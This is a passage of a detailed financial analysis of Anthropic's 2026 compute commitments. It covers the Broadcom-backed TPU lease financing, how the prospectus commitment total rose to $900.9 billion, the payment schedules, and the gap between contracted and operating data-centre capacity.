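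Broadcom protected itself in other ways too. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. If Anthropic missed certain payments, much of the remaining rent could fall due at once, and Anthropic might not be able to use the notes to pay it. The arrangement would help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash but might fail in a serious crisis.

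### The TPU deal, step by step

Most of the chip money comes from investors who don't sell chips. On 9 June 2026, Apollo (2026), an investment firm that manages large private credit funds, announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing with Blackstone and several banks. It pays for the chips in Anthropic's first TPU lease and works as follows:

1. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners formed a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own these chips and borrow against them. This is the AI XPV Platform that leases TPUs to Anthropic. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* gives the project's internal name as "Big Sky".
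2. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years, which gave lenders a predictable stream of rent.
3. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of debt. Investors added about $800 million of equity, the money that absorbs losses first, according to press reports that Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, cites.
4. The SPV borrows the money in stages as the racks arrive, and expects to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027. The lenders therefore never have much more money at risk than there are chips to seize.
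5. Anthropic pays rent, and the SPV uses it to pay interest and gradually repay the debt.

Reports of $36 billion describe an earlier version of the deal. Smalera lists the largest class of notes at $25 billion, but Epoch AI puts it at $24 billion in the final deal.

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
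| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The difference in interest rates between the A2 and B notes shows roughly what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. If the A2 notes paid the same rate as the B notes, the SPV would owe another $660 million a year and would have to recover it from Anthropic's rent. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because part of it compensates the B lenders for being repaid after the A2 lenders.

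Broadcom gets chip sales in return for the risk. It turns Google's TPU design into a chip that a factory can make, so an order for TPUs is also an order for Broadcom.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom could either take over the lease, keep paying the rent and find another use for the chips, or arrange for the SPV to sell them. After a sale, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom would make up any shortfall. The B lenders would get what was left, and the equity investors would come last.

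The table shows three possible sales if Anthropic stops paying when the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion. It leaves out interest and legal costs.

| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose | Equity investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
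| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

Broadcom said in its June quarterly report that it could owe at most $29 billion. The Paypers describes Broadcom's support as covering missed interest payments, but this must be incomplete, since five years of interest on the A1 and A2 notes would come to less than $10 billion. Most of the guarantee must cover the principal. Broadcom's risk will rise as the racks arrive and fall as Anthropic pays rent.

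No public filing gives a resale value for the chips, as Cape Fear Advisors notes, so nobody outside the deal can say which row of the table is most realistic. There are two reasons to expect a low price. The chips, like empty data centres, would probably be sold when other companies were selling too, and TPUs probably have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have written software for them.

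### Later deals and other guarantees

In October a larger deal followed the same model. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to a new SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries will start in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). At the June deal's price per gigawatt, the money would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, or about half of the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom is due to supply under the April agreement.

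This time lenders seem to have taken on more of the risk. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which has first claim on the equipment, according to *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), a Korean news report that cites Reuters. Broadcom supports that amount with a promise about the equipment's residual value, meaning what it will be worth later. The remaining $19.5 billion or so, 31% of the total, has no such protection, compared with 13% of the debt in the June deal. Broadcom has not published the conditions under which it would have to pay.

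Google's support for the five Fluidstack sites works similarly. If Fluidstack stopped paying rent at Lake Mariner, for example, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that would go towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75% at Lake Mariner, 2 percentage points more than on the A2 notes. Epoch AI thinks this reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. For Anthropic's direct lease in Kentucky, TeraWulf said in a filing that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments, but did not name the company.

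The guarantee for Volta Infra's data centre in Norway comes from a bank. J.P. Morgan issued a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, which is a promise to pay a named party if somebody else does not, according to *Anthropic's $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026). The terms need better confirmation because the article appeared on Forkast, a site that seems to be machine-written. Park reports that the letter shifts risk away from Volta, which was then seven months old. If the letter guarantees Anthropic's payments, it would cover about nine months of them. If it guarantees Volta's obligations, Anthropic may be the party that receives the money.

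Epoch AI concludes from the June deal and the Fluidstack loans that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near term. But Broadcom or Google backed those projects, while Nscale, which was still looking for financing in September, had no known guarantor of that kind. Lenders were willing to fund Anthropic's growth when a large supplier shared the risk, but there is much less evidence that they would do so on the same scale without one.

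Nvidia is trying to raise money with less of its own credit at stake. In August it announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. 황 contrasts this with Broadcom's approach, because Nvidia's partners are supposed to judge the value of the chips independently. The difference is limited, because the plan still relies on Nvidia's credit for up to a quarter of each deal, according to *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors also found that the plan had not closed any loans by mid-November.

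### Is the money going in a circle?

Many critics of AI spending call it circular, meaning that suppliers are funding their own sales. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom do all give Anthropic money or credit, and Anthropic spends heavily on their products.

It is harder to establish whether a supplier's money pays for its own products. Broadcom's would, because Anthropic can use the notes only to pay rent on chips. Anthropic can spend cash from selling shares on anything, so Google's $10 billion might pay Amazon's bill or salaries, or remain unspent. Until the autumn of 2026, most such cash seems to have stayed in the bank. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

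The criticism also assumes that Anthropic would buy less without this help. That is probably true of the leased TPUs. Some lenders accepted Anthropic's credit without protection, but they asked for a much higher interest rate, and in both deals they put most of their money into the notes that Broadcom supports. The Amazon and Microsoft contracts are different, because with $131 billion in cash, Anthropic could have signed them without selling either company any shares.

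If the help does produce extra sales, suppliers' results will make demand for AI look stronger than it is. For Broadcom the effect could be large. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in March that it would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports. The second figure is more than a third of the $115 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. (The two estimates add up to $63 billion, the sum that Semafor lists as Anthropic's agreed payments to Broadcom by 2027. Semafor's figure may therefore be a forecast of revenue, with no contract for that amount behind it.)

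Suppliers also record paper gains when Anthropic's valuation rises. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from its Anthropic investments in the first quarter of 2026. While a company is unlisted, such gains depend heavily on judgement. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' accounts and found that Amazon and Anthropic valued the same convertible notes $15.7 billion apart.

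The most serious concern is that one failure would cause several losses at the same companies. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose a major customer, might have to honour guarantees of up to $72.5 billion across the two SPVs, and would hold notes and shares worth much less. The guarantees will probably not peak at the same time, and Broadcom could recover some of the money from the chips. According to 황, the rating agency Moody's still warned that several large financings in a short period could increase Broadcom's financial risk. Campbell and Pau, writing in The Information, call the June deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has more money. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all the financing.

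Cape Fear Advisors expects trouble to develop more slowly, as "compression, not collapse". Lenders, landlords and rating agencies have written terms into their agreements that let them withdraw at set points if conditions get worse. Withdrawing would limit their losses, but Anthropic might not get computing it was counting on.

Customers already pay most of the bill, which is the best reply to the critics. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Over the first half of the year, by Mowshowitz's account, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Even in the third quarter, when it spent heavily on short-term compute, its operating costs exceeded revenue by only $567 million. That gap would have been far larger if Anthropic depended on its suppliers' money to pay them.

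This is convincing for the bills Anthropic had paid by then, but less so for the chips still to come. The $125.2 billion lease alone averages $25 billion a year, more than 60% of the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Suppliers have also put at least $41 billion into Anthropic's shares since April 2026, enough for about a year of compute at that rate. A small part of the money going from suppliers to Anthropic is revenue, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Claude themselves. The money from sales through their cloud marketplaces mostly comes from other businesses.

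Outsiders can't easily trace all these payments. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and in only four did both sides name the other in their 2026 filings. Akamai named Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic left Akamai out of its prospectus despite having committed about $11.6 billion to it. (That sum would also bring the $505 billion of large deals in the September tally to $516.6 billion, so Akamai is a better candidate than Riot for most of the missing $12 billion.)

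Four figures would do the most to settle the argument:

- **Broadcom's notes.** At the average rent, $42 billion would cover about 20 months of payments. If Anthropic issues few notes and pays in cash, Broadcom is lending little towards its own sales. If it issues all of them, Broadcom's credit will have covered a third of the rent.
- **Suppliers' own spending on Claude.** Subtracting it from revenue would show how much money comes from customers outside the loop.
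- **The price of a used TPU rack.** If racks keep their value, guarantees cost Broadcom little. If they don't, Broadcom has been selling chips and keeping much of the risk.
- **The interest rate on debt without a supplier's support.** The B lenders wanted 8.5% in June. If later lenders accept less, they are becoming more confident in Anthropic itself or in the value of the chips.

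## From $517 billion to $900.9 billion: what the prospectus counts as a commitment

Between early September and mid-November 2026, the published total for Anthropic's commitments rose by about $384 billion. Much of the rise came from agreements that earlier totals had left out, though Anthropic also signed and enlarged some contracts in that time.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Who gave it | What it covers |
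|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Up to $517 billion | The Information | Deals known to the press since October 2025 |
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Reuters, from the draft prospectus | Six partners |
| 26 October | $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for later TPUs |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
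| 28 October | About $800 billion | Parekh, Mowshowitz | Suppliers named in the prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic | The same, updated |

Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading, but the latest total in news coverage of the filings is from 10 November.

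### Why $517 billion and $518 billion nearly match

The September totals in the draft prospectus and the press tally differ by only about $1 billion, but the match is a coincidence. KSL gives the draft's amounts for each of the six partners, and they differ from the tally's amounts for every supplier.

| Supplier | Press tally | Draft prospectus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | $200 billion | $272.3 billion | +$72.3 billion |
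| SpaceX | $45 billion | $84.5 billion | +$39.5 billion |
| AMD | — | $20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Amazon | $100 billion | $110 billion | +$10 billion |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | $31.4 billion | +$1.4 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | $80 billion | — | −$80 billion |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | — | −$50 billion |
| Others | $12 billion | — | −$12 billion |
| Total | $517 billion | $518.2 billion | +$1.2 billion |

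The six-partner total leaves out Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda, which make up $130 billion of the press tally, but it has higher amounts for the suppliers on both lists, so the two totals are close. Combining the lists and taking the higher figure for each supplier would have given about $660 billion, or about $610 billion if the Fluidstack money overlaps with the Broadcom leases.

Reuters also reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The amounts for the Broadcom leases, Google, Amazon and Microsoft produce that share:

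161.2 + 111.1 + 110.0 + 31.4 = $413.7 billion

413.7 ÷ 518.2 = 79.8%

SpaceX and AMD account for the other fifth. Reuters described the total as "at least" $518 billion, but that included $84.5 billion for SpaceX, the most Anthropic might pay under agreements that were largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. A cautious investor reading the draft would have treated about $414 billion as firm.

### How the accounts sort the promises

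The prospectus also contains Anthropic's accounts, which group commitments by type instead of by supplier. Global Data Center Hub gives the two main categories at two dates:

| Category | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $54.6 billion | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started | $50.2 billion | $321.4 billion |

Neither category is on the balance sheet, though a lease moves onto it once the owner hands over the asset. If Anthropic agreed to lease chips for $1 billion a year for five years, it would report $5 billion of future rent in the notes to its accounts until the chips arrived. It would then record an asset for the right to use the chips and a liability for the rent. At 9% interest, the liability would be about $3.9 billion, because money due later is worth less than money due today.

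Suppose Anthropic instead promises to buy $1 billion of cloud service a year for five years. Each month it receives some computing, records the cost and pays the bill. The bills for later years never appear on the balance sheet as a lump sum, although Anthropic is just as obligated to pay them. This is why a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can report fairly little debt.

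A company normally reports only the part of a cancelable agreement that it cannot avoid, such as the payments during a notice period, and Anthropic seems to have done so with SpaceX. In the September draft, the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft came to $252.5 billion. If they were about the same on 30 June, all other suppliers accounted for only about $13 billion of the $265.6 billion in purchase commitments. That is too little to include the full value of SpaceX's contract, which then had a ceiling of about $45 billion.

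Adding the two categories gives $587.0 billion at the end of June, more than The Information's September total. Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the filing overlap, so the true figure may be lower. But the June figure predates the contracts with AMD, Nscale and Lambda, and Anthropic reported that agreements signed or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. The Information's total was therefore almost certainly well below what Anthropic had promised to spend by September.

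### Four totals from one prospectus

Anthropic's 26 October prospectus left the total for committed spending blank ("more than $[ ]"), with the number to follow in an amendment. Journalists had to work out their own totals, and they used different parts of the document.

Forlini added $417 billion of compute commitments and $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. She wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's accounts for that day show at most $104.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and it signed its largest contracts with Google, Broadcom and Amazon in the spring of 2026.

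Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December. A company's annual accounts usually include a note about important events between the end of the year and the date it finished the accounts. Forlini probably misread a statement about agreements signed *after* 31 December 2025 as one about agreements signed *on* that day. The amount fits this explanation, because Anthropic's commitments grew by up to $482 billion in the first half of 2026, and a note written before the end of June would have covered most of that growth.

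The same article dates the first agreements for Anthropic Direct to around 30 September 2026, the last day of a quarter. But Apollo announced the financing of Anthropic's first TPU lease in June, so this looks like the same mistake.

If the $417 billion comes from such a note, Forlini's total leaves out everything Anthropic signed before 2026 and most of what it signed that summer, and includes an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. The closeness of Forlini's total to the September totals is another coincidence.

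Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Of this, $389.9 billion was for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which leaves about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda. Leases for chips brought his total to as much as $750 billion. He did not itemise the leases, but the chip rent of $125.2 billion and the top estimate of $150 billion for later TPUs would account for the increase almost exactly:

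475 + 125.2 + 150 = $750.2 billion

Parekh put the total at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion for the Broadcom leases and about $115 billion for Google's cloud. Parekh's lease figure, which probably includes interest, is $36 billion higher than Kahn's. AMD's $20 billion could explain the rest of the difference between their totals.

The published amounts for suppliers in October total about $657 billion, so Parekh also seems to have included the estimate for later TPUs.

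### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion. According to Rijo, that figure covers purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". Eight days later Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion. It did not publish a list of suppliers that adds up to either total, but known contracts account for more than half of the increase since the September draft.

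| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | — | $518.2 billion |
| Google's minimum rises to $121.3 billion | +$10.2 billion | $528.4 billion |
| SpaceX's ceiling rises to $120.5 billion | +$36.0 billion | $564.4 billion |
| Microsoft's minimum rises to $44.9 billion | +$13.5 billion | $577.9 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | +$86.0 billion | $663.9 billion |
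| Akamai | +$11.6 billion | $675.5 billion |
| Volta Infra, Riot and CoreWeave | +$25.9 billion | $701.4 billion |
| Buildings from Fluidstack and TeraWulf (estimate) | +$53 billion | $754.4 billion |
| Unexplained | +$146.5 billion | $900.9 billion |

The estimate for buildings applies Riot's price to the five Fluidstack sites and TeraWulf's site in Kentucky, and it could be too low. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, very close to the $50 billion Fluidstack programme it had announced that November. If those were the same agreements, the Fluidstack entry should be about $16 billion higher and the unexplained amount lower by the same sum.

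SpaceX is a bigger uncertainty. The table includes the full $120.5 billion ceiling, just as the September draft included the full $84.5 billion. If Anthropic counted only the $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion it would owe before it could leave, the unexplained amount would be about $250 billion.

The lower SpaceX figure is more likely because it agrees with the purchase commitments of 30 June and with a detail from the November filing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that only about $4.3 billion of the payments due in the twelve months to September 2027 came from agreements with exercisable termination rights or unmet conditions. SpaceX alone would charge about $12.4 billion from June to September 2027, when Anthropic could already have left both SpaceX agreements. That is too much to fit within the $4.3 billion, so Anthropic must have either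 left those payments out or treated them as firm, which would be odd for a contract it can end on 90 days' notice.

Much of the unexplained amount is most likely leases with landlords Anthropic has not named. Of the leases that had not started by 30 June, at least $160 billion was for something other than Broadcom's chips. The five Fluidstack sites would account for about $34 billion of that, leaving about $126 billion. Those leases could explain most of the $146.5 billion, or about half of the $250 billion. Anthropic has signed more since June, including its agreement with Macquarie and GIC for new data centres, and the total may also include some of its long power contracts.

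The estimate for later TPUs cannot account for the $146.5 billion, although its upper end of $150 billion is close. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed value, and that the $895.4 billion excludes these payments. This range is $25 billion higher than the October estimate for TPUs, so Anthropic had either raised that estimate or added another agreement to it. These payments would bring Anthropic's expected spending under signed contracts to about $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

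### How much of the larger total is firm

Agreements with exercisable termination rights or unmet conditions made up $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%. The remaining 76% was firm, down from 80% in the September draft, but the firm amount rose from $414 billion to about $682 billion.

The two percentages measure somewhat different things. In the draft, most of the uncertain money was for SpaceX, and Anthropic could avoid paying it by giving notice. Many of the conditions in the November filing concern the suppliers, which may still have to raise money, find a site or get a regulator's approval, and Anthropic has to pay if they succeed.

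Three contracts with conditions of this kind total about $100 billion. Nscale has to finance its campus ($44.6 billion), Lambda needs the lease on its building ($34.9 billion), and AMD and Anthropic still had to settle terms including financing (more than $20 billion). Anthropic has not said which agreements make up the $213.8 billion, but these three are probably among them. Including them would also help explain the small amount due in the first year, because Nscale does not expect to deliver anything until the end of 2027. Data centres that landlords have yet to finance could account for much of the rest.

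These conditions give Anthropic some protection in a general slump. Lenders would be less willing to finance new data centres, some suppliers would fail to meet their conditions, and Anthropic's commitments would shrink. The conditions would help much less if customers left Claude for a rival's model while demand for AI stayed high. Suppliers could still raise the money and deliver the capacity, and Anthropic would have to pay for it.

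The remaining $682 billion is not completely certain either, because Anthropic can end its main cloud contracts if a supplier seriously breaches them.

### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the amendment of 10 November. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before 31 December 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

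The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the first year's $70.7 billion. The wording suggests this because it gives an end date but no separate start date. *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), an earlier EconoTimes article, supports this reading. It gives $69.8 billion for the first year and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and adds that most of the longer-term commitments fall after 2030. That is true only if the $447.5 billion includes the first year, which leaves $377.7 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030 and $447.9 billion after that. If the first year were separate, only about $378 billion would fall after 2030, less than the $447.5 billion due before then.

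On that reading, the latest schedule is:

| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments are almost twice what Anthropic was spending on compute at its third-quarter rate. Payments then rise by about two-thirds because suppliers will deliver most of the leased chips and buildings in 2027 and 2028, and Anthropic will pay rent on them in addition to its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

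Payments after 2030 average $30 billion a year but decline steeply. The Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033, as do five-year chip leases that start in 2028. Amazon's contract ends in April 2036. If Anthropic spreads its spending evenly over each contract, it will owe these three companies about $118 billion between the end of 2030 and April 2036. The bills for the last nine years should be mainly for rent and power under twenty-year contracts. A few payments may come even later, since a twenty-year lease on a building handed over in early 2028 runs until 2048.

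These are amounts Anthropic has already promised, so they are a poor forecast of what it will spend. A growing company would keep signing contracts, and the figures for the 2030s are low mostly because Anthropic has not yet ordered the chips it would use then. The schedule is a better guide to the next few years, though it still leaves out cancelable computing that Anthropic may keep and anything it rents at short notice. If the total excludes SpaceX's later payments, staying with SpaceX through September 2027 would raise the first year's bill by at least $12.4 billion, to about $83 billion.

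The increase between the two November filings was small by comparison, at $5.5 billion. About $0.9 billion of it falls in the first year, $3.2 billion between then and the end of 2030, and $1.4 billion later. Most of the new spending comes before 2031, which suggests that Anthropic was adding computing or chips rather than another twenty-year building.

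## Contracted gigawatts and running gigawatts

By November 2026, suppliers had probably switched on 3 to 4 of the roughly 15 gigawatts Anthropic had contracted for. Outsiders can only estimate the figure, partly because the industry uses "gigawatt" to mean several things.

### Four numbers for one site

At River Bend, a campus near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, Hut 8 is developing the site, Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPUs. Parekh gives figures that could each pass for the site's capacity:

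| What the number measures | River Bend |
|---|---|
| Size the developer hopes to reach | About 1,000 MW |
| Total power for the first phase | 330 MW |
| Power for computing equipment, under contract | 245 MW |
| Running in November 2026 | None |

The 1,000 megawatts is only an aim, just as the "up to 5 gigawatts" in Anthropic's Amazon agreement is only a maximum.

River Bend's total power is 330 megawatts, and its *IT power*, the power available to the servers, is 245 megawatts. Cooling and other supporting equipment account for the difference. Total power is 1.35 times IT power at this site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a ratio of about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site.

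The Information's tally of 14.8 gigawatts probably mixes IT power with total power. The Fluidstack figures are for IT power, but Anthropic's announcements about Amazon and Google use only the word "capacity". If the whole tally were total power, about 11 to 12 gigawatts would reach the chips.

IT power is also a maximum, and a site may use less. The amount of computing per megawatt varies too. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs planned for Lake Mariner, a Fluidstack site in New York, will do about 75% more work per megawatt than the chips at Amazon's largest site for Anthropic.

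### The delivery schedule

In October 2026, Parekh published a forecast of Anthropic's capacity from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. He cites no confirmation from Anthropic.

| Year | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | 5 GW |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW |
| 2028 | Over 15 GW |

Even the figure for 2025 is uncertain. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* presents 1.4 gigawatts as Anthropic's own number, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) traces it to a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

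The same memo projected that Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 gigawatts before the end of 2027, less than Measured AI expects. The difference may be because OpenAI underestimated a competitor or because the memo is older. Blockport mentions Anthropic's spring deals with Google, Broadcom and CoreWeave but not the slightly later ones with Amazon and SpaceX.

### What outside researchers can see

Epoch AI estimates capacity at individual sites from satellite images, permits, company statements and the number and type of chips. The table adds up its latest estimates, up to early November 2026, for the sites where it lists Anthropic as a user.

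| Supplier | Sites | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | New Carlisle, Madison, Ridgeland and Berwick | 1,657 MW |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 | 340 MW |
| SpaceX | Colossus 2, shared with other users | 946 MW |
| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner | 210 MW |
| Google | None identified | — |

The total is about 2.2 gigawatts without Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with SpaceX's own AI business and Cursor, the maker of a programming tool. SpaceX has not published each user's share. From December, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about 2.5 times what it agreed to pay in May. At the same price per GPU, that would cover roughly 1.2 gigawatts, almost everything the two Colossus sites could supply in early November. SpaceX also needs machines for Grok, so it must be adding capacity quickly or charging Anthropic more per GPU. It does seem to be adding capacity, since what looks like a later Epoch AI page lists Colossus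 2 at 1,246 megawatts.

The capacity Anthropic uses at Google is harder to check, because satellite images can show that a Google data centre is operating but not whose software runs on its chips. The best public figure is still Anthropic's October 2025 forecast that well over a gigawatt would come online in 2026.

If Google delivered one gigawatt, Anthropic had 3.2 to 4.2 gigawatts of IT power, or about 4.0 to 5.3 gigawatts of total power, depending on its share of Colossus 2. Measured AI's figure of 5 gigawatts for 2026 is therefore plausible as total power but looks high as IT power. The estimate leaves out smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave and any Nvidia chips Anthropic rents at other Amazon or Google sites.

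The Amazon total is also higher than Anthropic's announcement appears to suggest. Anthropic wrote in April of "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium capacity "coming online by the end of 2026". This probably means capacity added during 2026, because Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which would need about 0.87 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts each. If it means all the Trainium capacity Anthropic would have by then, Epoch AI has attributed too much of Amazon's capacity to Anthropic.

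Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity, estimated at 1,037 megawatts, could easily be 750 or 1,450. The estimate also includes two buildings that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts, by a rule of thumb, as running from 19 October. Its latest satellite image is from 3 June, when Amazon was still installing their generators and cooling equipment.

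Forecasts for 2027 depend much more on capacity that nobody can see yet. To match Measured AI's schedule, Anthropic's suppliers would have to add 4.5 gigawatts that year. Finishing all five Fluidstack sites would add 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to 1.5 gigawatts by February. Amazon's next 14 buildings at New Carlisle will probably not open until March 2028. Most of the rest would have to come from Google and Broadcom, whose new TPU capacity Anthropic expects "starting in 2027", or from AMD, Microsoft and sites that Anthropic has not named.

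### Late buildings

In February 2026, TeraWulf published targets for its three Anthropic buildings at Lake Mariner. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* compares those targets with actual progress.

| Building | IT power | TeraWulf's target | Running, by Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 MW | Mid-May 2026 | By the end of May 2026 |
| 2 | 168 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | End of October 2026 |
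| 3 | 168 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 | End of March 2027 |

The first building opened roughly on time, and drone footage from 8 May shows its cooling units working. The second building's opening date is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an increase from 42 to 210 megawatts on 31 October, but software generates that log from the dataset, and in August Epoch AI had already forecast that date.

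TeraWulf's accounts support the view that the second building missed its target. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $76.2 million, including about $63 million from data centre leases. At the rent per megawatt of TeraWulf's Kentucky lease, based on the value given in *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B* (Chen, 2026), $63 million would pay for about 107 megawatts over a quarter. That is close to the 100 megawatts, 58 of them for another tenant, that Epoch AI counts at Lake Mariner without the second building. A full quarter's rent on the second building would have brought in about $100 million more.

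Epoch AI estimated that the first 168 megawatts at Barber Lake in Texas would come online on 30 December 2026. The developer, Cipher, now plans to hand over data halls between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026). Part of the site will probably open as much as three months after Epoch AI's date.

Amazon's two newest buildings at New Carlisle also took longer than earlier ones. Epoch AI usually assumes five months from a finished roof to a working building, which would have had them running in late June. Epoch added four months to that estimate because the cooling equipment was unfinished. Amazon had published no target for these buildings, so the extra time does not necessarily mean they were late.

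Investors were already worrying about unfinished sites. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*, reports that TeraWulf's chief executive rejected analysts' description of its incomplete data centres as stranded assets, arguing that they had misunderstood the order in which the company builds.

### What holds up construction

To get power, a developer needs a grid connection and transformers, and the utility may have to build new lines or power stations first. In the construction trade magazine ENR, an industry executive describes projects that broke ground and then slowed because of limited energy. She adds that denser AI chips force some developers to redesign cooling and power systems, and that shortages of workers and parts lengthen schedules.

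The former bitcoin miners among Anthropic's suppliers had a head start. Parekh writes that they had picked up sites the big cloud companies missed or rejected, including old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects.

Developers that generate electricity on site need turbines and an air permit instead. Anthropic has bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Better Data Center Project. That secures equipment before Anthropic needs it, but the generators still need sites, a fuel supply and permission to run.

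Plans for sites with their own power plants can change a lot before construction. Forkast describes a proposed Google-backed campus for Anthropic that grew from 612 megawatts to 1.6 gigawatts after March 2026. Forkast is a weak source, but such changes are common enough that a site's proposed capacity is a poor guide to what will open.

Local opposition can stop or delay a permit even when the equipment is ready. Data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, partly because of electricity prices.

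Chips can be late too. Most of Anthropic's new TPUs depend on one supplier, Broadcom, and all the AI chips Anthropic uses need fast memory, which comes mainly from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. A site can open only when its power, building and chips are all ready. Developers are trying to shorten the part of the schedule they control. The equipment maker Vertiv says that assembling power, battery and cooling units in a factory halves installation time.

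### What a month is worth

Anthropic could bring in at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue if River Bend's 245 megawatts opened one month early, according to investor and analyst estimates that Parekh cites from The Information. Renting the chips from a cloud provider might cost about $200 million a month, which would leave a gross margin of about 85%.

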